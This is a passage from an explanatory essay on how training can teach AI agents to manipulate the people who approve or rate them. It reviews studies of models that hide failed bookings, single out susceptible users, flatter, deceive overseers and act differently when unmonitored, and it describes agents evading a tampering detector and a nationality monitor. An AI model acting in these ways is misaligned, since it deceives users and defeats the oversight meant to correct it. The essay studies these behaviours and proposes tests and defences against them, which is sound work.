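One reason is that an outer loop that compares learners after several steps can select those that have benefited from their own earlier investments. A different outer loop, trained on the total reward over an interval, had the same effect whenever the interval was longer than one step. But population-based training had this effect even with one-step intervals. Krueger and colleagues explain how, using an example of five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns ½, so the outer loop copies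 it over a second learner. At the next step, the second learner earns ½ by defecting because its last move was to cooperate, while the first earns −½ because it defected the step before. The outer loop then replaces the first with a copy of the second, which is also a defector. These two keep replacing each other while the other three keep cooperating.

An agent can learn to act on the incentive without an outer loop. Q-learning that gave no weight to future rewards ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, because an agent that usually repeats its last move seldom sees what defecting earns after cooperation. This happened only from a particular starting point, and without it the agent always learned to defect.

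Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. The recommender learned only to predict the next click. The researchers ran 20 trials with an outer loop that selected the most accurate recommenders, and 20 without it. With the outer loop, recommenders became accurate sooner, the mix of readers changed faster, and readers' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left.

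Greater accuracy might explain part of this, so they compared recommenders that were equally accurate. Those with the outer loop had changed their readers more when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. The simulation makes readers drift in every run, so it can't show that real readers would drift. It does show that the outer loop increases the drift, but only if the mix of readers changes faster than their interests do.

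The developer of Dana's assistant could set up such a loop without meaning to. Suppose there are 20 versions, each serving its own customers and trained on one month at a time, and every six months the developer keeps the versions with the best current ratings. One version happened to push bundles in its first month, perhaps through a fault. By the sixth month its customers score their contracts at 8 while the other customers score theirs at 5, so the developer copies it. A company makes the same kind of selection when it compares versions of a product by customer satisfaction and releases the winner, even if nobody calls this training. The same could happen with the asking assistant, since a version that happened to spend its first month earning Dana's trust would later get 70 approvals in 100 instead of 40.

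In the dilemma, Krueger and colleagues largely stopped this by moving the learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that the benefits of an investment went to whichever learner came next. In the news service, the same method had no noticeable effect on the drift, possibly because the copies had become too different for a single policy to suit them all.

### Language-model agents

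These experiments show that the choice of algorithm can decide whether an agent acts on an incentive, but they don't settle whether a language-model agent will. The proofs about Q-learning and Sarsa assume small problems in which the agent repeatedly tries every action in every situation. A language model will learn to use false deadlines only if it sometimes writes one during training. The text it learned from makes that quite likely, and training can reinforce even a single well-rewarded example. The model is less likely to stumble on a way to change someone's taste slowly. Carroll and colleagues note that an agent can't carry out, during training, any influence that takes more steps than its horizon, so an assistant trained on tasks that last an afternoon would not come across a strategy that takes three months to work.

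The algorithms also differ. Proximal and group relative policy optimisation are policy-gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of well-rewarded actions. Langlois and Everitt tested one simple method of this kind in a game with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, where the environment tends to carry out whichever action the policy makes least likely. Evolution strategies earned 0.55 on average, Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa −0.46, and the policy-gradient method −0.54. They report that the policy-gradient method behaves differently from all the others and leave a precise explanation to future work, so none of the four policies in the supervisor experiment can be used to predict a language model's.

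Overman and Bayati provide more direct evidence. They fine-tuned two 30-billion-parameter language models by policy gradient, one to act as the agent and one to play its human overseer. The tasks were everyday tasks with vague instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock or placing a trade. The models shared a reward that penalised safety violations and the trouble of asking and overseeing. The agent learned to ask at risky points and act alone elsewhere, which reduced violations. So a language model can learn to take oversight into account, and with a shared reward this one learned to seek it. But the agent could only choose whether to ask or act, not how to word a request, so the experiment couldn't test whether it would learn to slant its requests.

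Rewarding a whole task at once can also create an incentive that a short horizon doesn't remove. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual form of RLHF to an objective that judges everything that happened by the person's state of mind at the end. Suppose Dana has come to like bundles by the end of a month, when the developer asks her to rate the whole month. She rates it 8, but would have rated it 1 by her old taste. A month of custom contracts would have scored 5. The assistant gains 3 points by pushing bundles within a single month, but would have lost 4 if she had rated each contract as it arrived.

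Before any of this training, a language model learns to predict the next word, a task with a very short horizon. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) raises the possibility that even such a model could act on long-term incentives, if it reasoned that its future copies would make the same choice it makes now. It might then accept a worse prediction now to make later text easier to predict. The paper does not test this speculation with an experiment.

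There is firmer evidence that training can strengthen a behaviour that the reward doesn't favour. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) took a model that already behaved differently when it believed it was being monitored, and trained it further only on monitored tasks, where following the company's policy always earned the most. The training could amplify this difference even though behaving differently when unmonitored brought no advantage. The runs lasted only 20 steps each and the researchers had prepared the model beforehand, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary training. But a developer can't conclude that an agent will treat Dana the same way when nobody is checking just because the reward gives it no incentive to do otherwise.

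## Looking for the behaviour in trained systems

Small simulations can show that a learning algorithm is able to pursue an incentive, but Dana's assistant would be a language model that people rate. For language models that learn from people's reactions, there is a controlled experiment and a well-documented case from a commercial product. Research on agents that ask permission has mostly studied the people who answer.

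### Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chat model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Companies have an interest in using these kinds of ratings from real users because users supply them for free and satisfied users come back. The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. It is small, with eight billion parameters, compared with 30 billion for each of the models that Overman and Bayati trained.

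Training ran in rounds, each starting with the model updated in the previous one. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and another language model, playing the user, rated the conversations. The researchers then trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which needs only a rating for each conversation and so suits real products, where users seldom compare two replies to the same message.

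They built four settings, with 128,000 different opening situations between them.

| Setting | The simulated user | What the user rates well | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs | Support for doing it | To encourage it |
| Booking | Asks for a ticket, and the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | To hide the failure |
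| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | The conversation after a good experience of it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Reveals an opinion while asking a question | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In the booking setting, the user can't see that the tool has failed. When the model mentioned the error, the user tended to give a thumbs-down, and training taught the model to stop mentioning it. Instead, it sometimes claimed the booking had gone through, sometimes questioned the trip, for instance asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather, and sometimes kept asking for details as though nothing had happened.

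Dana's inferring assistant could learn the same habit if a supplier's website rejected a cancellation. If the assistant's summary listed the contract as cancelled anyway, Dana would give it a good rating, because the invoice that contradicts it would arrive after she had rated it.

Before this training, the model behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful replies became common within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. They arose only through random variation in the model's own replies, so an ordinary safety-trained model evidently produces enough slightly bad replies for training to reinforce.

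Each conversation lasted only one or two exchanges, which is too short to test a slow change in what users want. The model's tactics are more like the flattery in Dana's monthly summary, which earns a reward immediately, than the month of bundles. The advice setting comes closest to an investment, because the model first talks the user into something and gets better ratings later. In this setting, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic, simulated users have a good experience whenever they make the harmful choice.

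### When only 2% of users are susceptible

Most people in a therapy-style conversation would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging a relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated that setting with two kinds of user, and let the model read background notes on each user. Some users rewarded encouragement to relapse, and their notes hinted that they were gullible or relied heavily on the chatbot. The others rewarded sound advice, and their notes suggested that they made their own decisions.

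Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The model can give each group the replies that group rates highly, so a small minority is enough to teach the behaviour, provided that the model can identify its members. The notes may have made this easier than it would be with real users, who don't come with a description of their weaknesses. But an assistant can learn from six months of Dana's messages whether she checks its claims.

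Williams and colleagues then ran standard safety tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model, and sometimes better. Mixing safety examples into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved the test scores, so a developer relying on the scores would have thought the problem was shrinking.

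Reading the models' reasoning didn't settle the matter either. When the researchers gave trained models a private space to think before replying, some of the reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but more often it justified whatever the training had rewarded. A developer who searched the reasoning of Dana's assistant for a plan to deceive her might find only an argument that good news is kinder.

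The users, their ratings and their vulnerabilities were all simulated, and the model is small and old by 2026 standards. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective, but their experiment can't confirm that for current models. A similar effect appeared with a different reward in the 2026 persuasion experiment, where a model rewarded only for success found shortcuts its designers didn't want. User ratings have also had a similar but milder effect in a commercial product.

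### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then powering ChatGPT, and restored an earlier version within days. OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the withdrawn model as overly flattering or agreeable.

OpenAI later gave a fuller account in *Expanding on sycophancy*. It said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, OpenAI says it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal.

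User feedback was therefore one suspected cause among several. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison of the same model trained with and without the new signal, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings. OpenAI's account fits the simulated results, but it describes a model that flattered people generally, not one that had learned to pick out susceptible users.

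Before releasing a promising model, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's offline tests missed the problem. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it because the user comparison gave good results.

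Those results came from the same kind of reaction that had helped to train the model. Comparing versions this way is also an outer loop, and a month of it would favour a flattering version of Dana's assistant over an honest one.

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with flattery that people come to resent, but flattery that keeps working would still be rewarded. In Dana's case, it would also make the shift towards bundles worthwhile. A developer who gives more weight to long-term satisfaction needs some other way to measure whether users' tastes are changing.

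### How people answer permission prompts

Anthropic reports a 97% approval rate for prompts about individual actions, and *Let the Agent Do It?* cites a figure of 93% from an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. That post also describes users who stop paying close attention to what they approve. Neither number proves carelessness, because an attentive user would also approve 97 of every 100 commands if those 97 were routine. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands is better evidence, because those commands should have been rejected and most testers approved them.

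Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and that 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* identifies approve-all settings as a cause in 80 of its 290 reports, limits in the software around the agent in 218, and model errors in 168. Many reports had several causes. People report accidents far more readily than uneventful sessions, so these counts can't show how risky it is to switch the prompts off.

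Of the 107 software practitioners who answered the permission questions in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default (they could choose more than one answer). About a third said they had become less careful over time. Most said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges (76.6%) and at unexpected requests (63.6%).

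Respondents probably describe themselves too favourably. In the same survey, 73% claimed to fully understand what their agents do, but almost half of the 18 people interviewed beforehand said they understood this only partly or not at all. The surveys and interviews still show what an agent could exploit. For example, 57% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission when experience or reputation had led them to trust the tool or its vendor. The trust-building month in Dana's shop relies on this tendency.

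People outside the software industry also struggle to set permissions. Wu and colleagues asked 205 participants what data a future assistant should be allowed to share in various invented situations. Participants commonly allowed too much or too little, but their decisions were fairly predictable. A model guessed 66.9% correctly without seeing any of a person's earlier choices, and seeing one to four of them improved that by 10.8%. Such predictions help an agent avoid asking pointless questions, but they would equally help it find offers that Dana will approve without much thought.

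Permissions tend to stay in place once people grant them. Wang and colleagues observe that "always allow" clicks and session-wide permissions only widen what an agent may do, and that no production system they examined has a principled way to narrow it again. Dana might give standing permission during one busy week and never look at it again.

### Three ways of approving the same day

One experiment compared methods of approval directly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people who don't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

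The first group approved or refused every action. The second saw only the actions that an automated review passed on to them. The third wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Everyone read the same neutral description of each action.

| Method | People | Prompts per person | Excess actions approved when asked | Excess actions carried out |
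|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| Automated review first | 44 | 10.0 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| Own rules first | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% | 60.4% |

The people who wrote rules let through the most excess actions. They rarely decided in advance, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When asked, they approved two thirds of the excess actions. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

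The automated review referred all seven excess actions to a person every time, and people approved nearly half of them. A gate can therefore refer the right actions and still depend on the approver's judgement.

The groups differ in ways that limit the comparison. The study added people to the rule-writing group after the first round of random assignment. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between that group and the approve-everything group remained statistically reliable. The rule writers also saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask" for that kind of action, so the comparison leaves out people who had firmly refused. Writing a rule may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test this. All three groups reported similar feelings of control.

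Approval also varied greatly with the action. In the group that saw everything, 88.2% allowed the assistant to call the airport, but only 20.6% allowed it to announce publicly that they were travelling. An agent rewarded for execution would therefore have more incentive to slant its request for the public post. Doing so could raise approval by up to 79 percentage points, compared with at most 12 for the airport call.

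### Inattention and learned influence

These studies show that people often approve things they shouldn't, which makes asking permission a weaker safeguard. They don't show that an agent has learned to influence the person approving, because no agent in them adapted its requests to win approval. The assistant in the simulated day followed a script and used neutral wording. Anthropic's researchers swapped in the dangerous commands themselves. The interviews and surveys recorded what practitioners said about their own habits.

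Anthropic's data on real sessions can't isolate learned influence either. Among sessions that the company's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with its automated check. Users chose which mode to work in, and those who chose manual approval may have had different projects. Even if manual approval caused the whole difference, user fatigue would explain it as well as persuasive requests from the agent would.

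Some behaviour looks more like deception. In the reports of mishandled files where the agent's reaction was known, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, 21% admitted the harm and apologised, and 11% gave a false account, for instance by inventing test results. The false accounts resemble the lies about bookings, but we can't tell from a public complaint what the agent's training rewarded. A model might also confidently report something false because it is mistaken.

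Anthropic also disclosed in August 2026 that its models had attempted actions well beyond what its staff had authorised, and that its automated check had stopped these attempts. An agent that exceeds its permission bypasses the approver, which is a different failure from persuading her to say yes.

Current models can influence an approver when told to. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had one language model submit requests to a second, which acted as overseer and had a written policy to apply. The requests concerned data protection, computer code and research methods, and each had a fault that gave the overseer grounds to refuse. The researchers instructed the first model to persuade, deceive or threaten the overseer, and compared the results with runs without that instruction.

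Averaged over the three kinds of review, the instruction to deceive raised approvals by 31 percentage points, the instruction to persuade by 19, and the instruction to threaten by 6. Every model tested turned some refusals into approvals. Part of the effect comes from persistence, because the instructed model could keep arguing after a refusal, for up to four messages, while the comparison runs ended at the first decision. Dana's assistant would have the same advantage if it could resubmit a declined offer.

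A rise of 19 percentage points would gain the asking assistant 1.9 points on a payroll switch worth 10, nearly twice what it loses by slanting. Dana may be harder or easier to sway than a language model. The result applies more directly to automated approvers, which are becoming common. Anthropic, for example, announced in October 2026 that it would extend its automated check to most of its Claude apps. But that check judges each action, while Smith and colleagues tested overseers that hold a conversation, so their figures don't apply to it.

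Their experiment measured an ability, and there is much less evidence that training produces the behaviour without an instruction. That evidence comes from similar situations. Williams and colleagues' model learned to deceive users who rated it afterwards. The same paper cites work by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions. A rater's verdict resembles an approval, and misleading the rater is rewarded for the same reason as misleading Dana, although neither group of models needed anyone's permission to act.

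The evidence that agents have learned to manipulate their approvers is therefore thin and indirect, though there is strong evidence that approvers are inattentive. High approval rates in a deployed product don't show manipulation, because tired users could produce the same rates as a persuasive agent. Anthropic reports how often users approve requests, but not how the wording of those requests has changed from one model to the next. To test for manipulation, a developer would have to compare agents that differ only in whether they are rewarded for getting approval.

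### A test plan

If the developer of Dana's assistant wants to know whether training has taught either version to manipulate customers, three comparisons would answer most of the question. They should use measures that aren't part of the reward, because the GPT-4o update did well on the kind of ratings that had helped train it.

The first comparison concerns the wording of requests. The developer trains the asking version twice, from the same starting model and on the same offers. One run gives 10 points whenever a switch goes through. The other scores the quality of the proposal, judged against the supplier's terms, whether or not the customer approves. Both trained versions and the starting model then write requests for a new set of offers. The starting model's requests show which bad habits, such as putting "last chance" in a subject line, came before this training.

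A reviewer who doesn't know which version wrote a request checks it against the supplier's terms, including whether it states the fee for correcting a payslip and whether the deadline is real. The reviewer also records how often each version asks again after a refusal, when it asks, and what it bundles into the request. If the version rewarded for approval omits more drawbacks, training has taught it to omit them. The developer should repeat each training run several times.

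Asking a second language model whether a message is manipulative would be a poor substitute for this checking. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) told assistants to steer simulated users towards bad decisions, then tested whether models could detect these assistants. When asked a yes-or-no question, the detectors almost never flagged an honest assistant but missed 73% of the manipulative ones. Scoring each conversation from 0 to 10 and flagging anything above a low threshold cut the misses to 20%. The detectors did best on financial decisions, perhaps because misleading claims about money are easier to recognise, which is mildly encouraging for software contracts.

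For the second comparison, the developer varies how easily the simulated customers are swayed. Some should respond to pressure and flattery and others should ignore them, and in at least one training run only a small minority should be susceptible. To test the trained assistant, the developer keeps the offer and the customer's message the same and changes only the customer's background, so that one customer usually follows advice and another checks every figure. If the assistant mentions the payslip fee only to the customer who checks figures, it is targeting the one who follows advice.

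Random sampling could easily miss this. If 2% of customers are susceptible, there is about a 13% chance that 100 randomly chosen conversations include none of them, and one or two odd messages among 100 would look like mistakes. The test set should include many susceptible customers, with results reported separately for each group, and conversations that run to several messages. Pi and colleagues' simulated users accepted manipulative advice in 15% of scenarios at first, but in 36% when the assistant had an extra exchange and time to plan.

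For the version that infers preferences, the developer uses the paired runs described earlier, one with customers whose tastes can change and one with customers whose tastes are fixed. The reviewer then compares the invoices with monthly summaries instead of requests.

The third comparison needs real customers, who should know that they are in a study. The developer randomly assigns some to use the assistant and others to receive only reminders of renewal dates. Before the study and again a year later, someone other than the assistant gives everyone the test suggested earlier for Dana, a choice between a bundle and custom contracts, both described fairly. The second test takes place a few weeks after the last summary. If the two groups' choices have drifted apart, the assistant has influenced what its customers want.

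To find out whether the agent informed or misled users, the developer can ask those who switched to bundles why they did so, then check whether those reasons are true. For example, users may be right that bundles save them an evening a month but wrong that bundles are cheaper.

For the asking version, the year-end test should include identical, plainly worded requests to both groups of customers, whose assistants differ only in what training rewarded. Suppose new customers approve 40 of every 100 such requests. After a year, customers approve 50 if their assistant was not rewarded for approval and 60 if it was. The first 10 points of the increase come from habit, or from trust in any assistant that asks regularly. The other 10 come from something the assistant learned to do because approval was rewarded. The comparison separates approval fatigue from the agent's influence, provided that both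 versions ask about equally often.

The smaller the effect the developer wants to detect, the more customers these studies need. The table assumes one answer from each customer, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% significance threshold.

| Difference to detect | Needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Approval of 40% against 70% | About 40 customers |
| Approval of 50% against 60% | About 390 customers |
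| Approval of 40% against 43% | About 4,200 customers |
| Tastes 0.12 standard deviations apart, as in the study of X's feed | About 1,100 customers |

A developer with a few hundred customers could detect crude manipulation but not a slight, steady bias. The developer could easily collect thousands of answers from simulated customers, but these would show only what the assistant would do to people who behave as the simulation assumes.

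The assistant may also behave better when it recognises a test, so the developer should take part of the sample from requests and summaries that the assistant wrote to customers in normal use, with the customers' consent, and check those against the suppliers' terms in the same way.

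## Removing the incentive to influence the approver

Slanting a request benefits the assistant when $(p_s - p)\,V > c$. The developer of Dana's assistant already raises $c$, what the assistant loses by slanting, by checking one request in twenty and deducting points for misleading ones. The developer can also change what a yes is worth to the assistant, change how training uses Dana's answers, or limit how far the wording of a request can sway her.

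### Paying the same for a yes and a no

So far, a refused request has earned nothing. If the developer pays $R$ for a refusal, only the difference between the two payments matters, and slanting pays when

$$(p_s - p)(V - R) > c.$$

Suppose both payments are 10. A plain payroll request then earns 10 whatever Dana answers, and a slanted one earns 9 after the average deduction of 1. Slanting would gain nothing even without the deduction. The assistant also has no reason to wait for a busy Saturday, bundle the payroll switch with the till renewal, or bypass the gate.

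The payments don't have to be exactly equal. Slanting is a loss for any $R$ above about 6.7 if it adds 30 percentage points to the chance of approval, and for any $R$ above about 8.3 if it adds 60.

Giving the assistant the same reward whatever Dana answers also removes its incentive to look for good offers. In the earlier example, a search lowered its reward by 2 but found a supplier that she would approve 70% of the time. The table shows the assistant's average reward for each choice when the developer rewards different things.

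| What the developer pays for | No request | First offer, plain | First offer, slanted | Better offer, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Any request, whatever the answer | 0 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Each contract, with or without a request | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| The quality of the offer, whatever the answer | 0 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

If any request earns 10, the assistant does best by sending the first offer it finds, and it gains by sending as many requests as it can invent. A flat 10 for each contract, whether or not the assistant asks, removes the incentive to send extra requests, but it also removes any reward for asking. If writing a request takes any effort, the assistant then does best by never asking.

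Rewarding the assistant for the quality of the offer avoids this. In the table, a reviewer compares each offer with Dana's needs and scores the first one 4 and the better one 7, whatever she answers. The assistant does best by finding the better offer and describing it plainly. But its reward now depends on the reviewer's opinion, so if the reviewer relies on the assistant's summary, the assistant gains by misleading the reviewer. A reviewer who reads the supplier's contract is harder to mislead than Dana is when she answers between customers, but costs more.

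Giving the assistant the same reward whichever answer Dana gives removes its incentive to influence that answer, but not its incentive to keep her as a user. If she removes the assistant after three months, it loses nine months of reward, so an assistant with a year-long horizon still gains by keeping her content. The developer can also accidentally restore the incentive to win approval by comparing approval rates to choose which version to release. This selection is the same kind of outer loop that made short-sighted learners act on long-term gains.

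### Paying for benefit that someone checks later

As in the off-switch game, an assistant rewarded according to how much Dana actually benefits does better by making an honest payroll request, for a reward of 5, than by manipulating Dana into saying yes, for a reward of 1. To reward the assistant this way, the developer has to measure how much Dana benefits.

For the payroll switch, the developer needs to know what the new supplier cost over the year, including fees for correcting payslips, and how many payslips were wrong. The developer also needs an estimate of what the old supplier would have cost over the same period. These figures should come from records the assistant can't alter, such as bank statements, and the developer has to wait until the drawbacks have had time to appear. The developer can't use Dana's own rating, because the assistant can influence it.

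Experimental evidence supports judging advice by its results. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to help people choose between three products. The chatbot sees every feature, but the customer must ask whether a product meets their requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. A customer who rates the chat immediately is partly predicting how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can inflate that prediction. Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings given by simulated customers after they learned whether the product met their requirement. They then tested both with 200 people.

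| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The real value is −1 for a product that lacks the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and 1 for the cheapest suitable product. People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, so their initial ratings did not show that one was misleading them.

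During training, a language model simulated the outcomes. Liang and colleagues argue that this model can remove the incentive to mislead even if it is inaccurate, as long as the outcomes don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. For Dana's assistant, a simulation could follow each payroll switch through a year with fixed hours and a year with weekend workers. But it would penalise only the drawbacks that somebody had thought to include. It is easy to specify whether a television has 8K resolution, but the value of a payroll supplier depends on many things that no table lists.

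An imperfect check can still remove the incentive to slant a request. Suppose the check misses a fraction $m$ of the bad switches and scores them $+10$ instead of $-8$. An engineered yes is worth $1 + 9m$, against 5 for an honest request, so slanting scores higher only if the check misses more than four in nine bad switches. This holds if the misses are random. A check that covers only monthly prices never catches the payslip fee, so the assistant has as much reason as before to leave the fee out of its request.

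The method also gives the developer less to learn from. Offers that Dana refuses produce no outcome, and the ones she accepts take months to produce one. In a year, each customer would provide only a handful of payroll switches.

### Scoring an action that the agent didn't take

Another approach is to keep Dana's approval as the training signal but separate it from what the agent has just done. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes this for agents that can corrupt their own feedback. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and submits the other, the query, to a supervisor. The supervisor scores how good the query would be in the present situation, including its long-term effects. Training then makes the query more or less likely according to its score, while the action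 the agent carried out gets no score.

Suppose the assistant can compare payroll suppliers, which deserves a score of 6, or spend the shop's money on a gift voucher for Dana, which deserves 1. The voucher puts her in such a good mood that she adds 8 to any score she gives that day. If she scores each action after the assistant takes it, comparing suppliers earns 6 and buying the voucher earns 9, so the assistant learns to buy vouchers.

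With decoupled approval, the assistant draws its action and its query separately. If it buys a voucher half the time, Dana is in a generous mood half the time, whichever query she is scoring. On average, the comparison then scores $6 + 4 = 10$ and the voucher $1 + 4 = 5$, so the comparison correctly leads by 5.

The same reasoning works in general. Let $k$ be the query, $\delta(k)$ the score it deserves, and $b$ the boost from whatever the agent did. A policy-gradient method changes the policy $\pi$ by an average amount proportional to

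$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k) + b)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\big].$$

Here $\nabla \log \pi(k)$ is the direction of change that makes $k$ more likely. This direction averages to zero over actions drawn from the policy because probabilities always sum to 1. The boost is independent of $k$, so it drops out. Raising every score by the same amount therefore can't make one action more likely at the expense of another.

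Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional room where an agent collects apples. The recorded feedback depends on the positions of some blocks in the room, so the agent can change it by pushing or throwing them. They compared several ways of training the agent and counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback differed much from the true feedback.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
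|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty when a detector reports tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with feedback the agent can't reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure feedback had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate presumably reflects accidental contact. The approval rows show the policy-gradient versions; with Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. The agent trained against the detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting the detector off.

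These results come from two training runs for each method. The approval came from a program that already knew which actions led to apples, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do as supervisors.

The developer could apply the method to payroll requests by having the assistant draft two requests for each offer. The assistant sends one to Dana, and her answer decides whether the switch goes ahead but isn't used in training. A reviewer scores the other, which the assistant doesn't send. Because the assistant doesn't learn from Dana's refusals, it resembles the agents whose algorithms ignore refusals. It has no incentive to ask her at a good moment or to earn her trust by sorting invoices.

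The agent can still gain by slanting, however. The proof assumes that tampering changes every score by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings, because some actions raise only their own scores. Leaving the payslip fee out of a draft is one such action. If the reviewer sees only the draft, the omission improves the draft's score just as it would have improved Dana's answer. To remove that gain, the reviewer has to compare the draft with the supplier's terms.

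To explain their method, Uesato and colleagues describe a simpler one in which the agent describes its proposed action to a supervisor, who scores it before the agent acts. The action then can't corrupt the score. This works for an agent that might tamper by acting, but an agent that asks permission can tamper through its description of the action.

Decoupling also takes more human effort. Someone has to read a second draft for every offer and judge it without seeing what it would have led to, which is harder than judging a result. The simulated agents needed about 100 million steps of experience, and Uesato and colleagues list this as a limitation.

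### One-step learning with a far-sighted overseer

Much of the improvement in the apple room came before decoupling. Agents trained on approval of their own actions counted only the current step's score, and they moved a block only when they came across one on their way to the apples. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) builds a method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, on this kind of short-sightedness.

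It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which several steps together earn a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. Dana's assistant does this when it spends a month sorting invoices so that she will approve more payroll offers later. In place of the rewards that come after an action, MONA uses an overseer's judgement. In situation $s$, the agent learns to choose the action $a$ with the highest value of

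$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without observing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways whose value the overseer can see beforehand.

The month of sorting invoices gained the assistant 29 points over a year, all from later approvals. Under MONA, sorting earns only what the overseer thinks it is worth. If the overseer gives 1 point for tidier records, a plain payroll request, worth 4 points, is the better choice. The trust gained by sorting would add to the assistant's reward only if the overseer gave points for it.

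Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings, two with a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model and one with a small simulated grid.

| Setting | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Correct but trivial tests, so that poor programs passed | More varied tests, and programs that did better on independent ones |
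| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | To hide the nationality in the tone of the summary | To decide without it |
| Push one of two boxes into a hole watched by a camera | To block the camera with one box and score twice | To push in one box |

In the loan setting, the researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances did so 70% of the time. The ordinary agent described the same figures more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality was almost never triggered. When the researchers changed the nationality on test applications, the ordinary agent's decisions became much worse and the MONA agent's did not.

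The MONA agent did as well as possible without using nationality, and so received less reward than the ordinary agent. It also received less measured reward in the programming task, although its programs were better.

#### A single request can still pay

Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to prove that an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has an instrumental control incentive on all states and rewards from the present step onwards, whereas a MONA agent has one only on the present state, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval. They acknowledge that a MONA agent can therefore still gain by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well.

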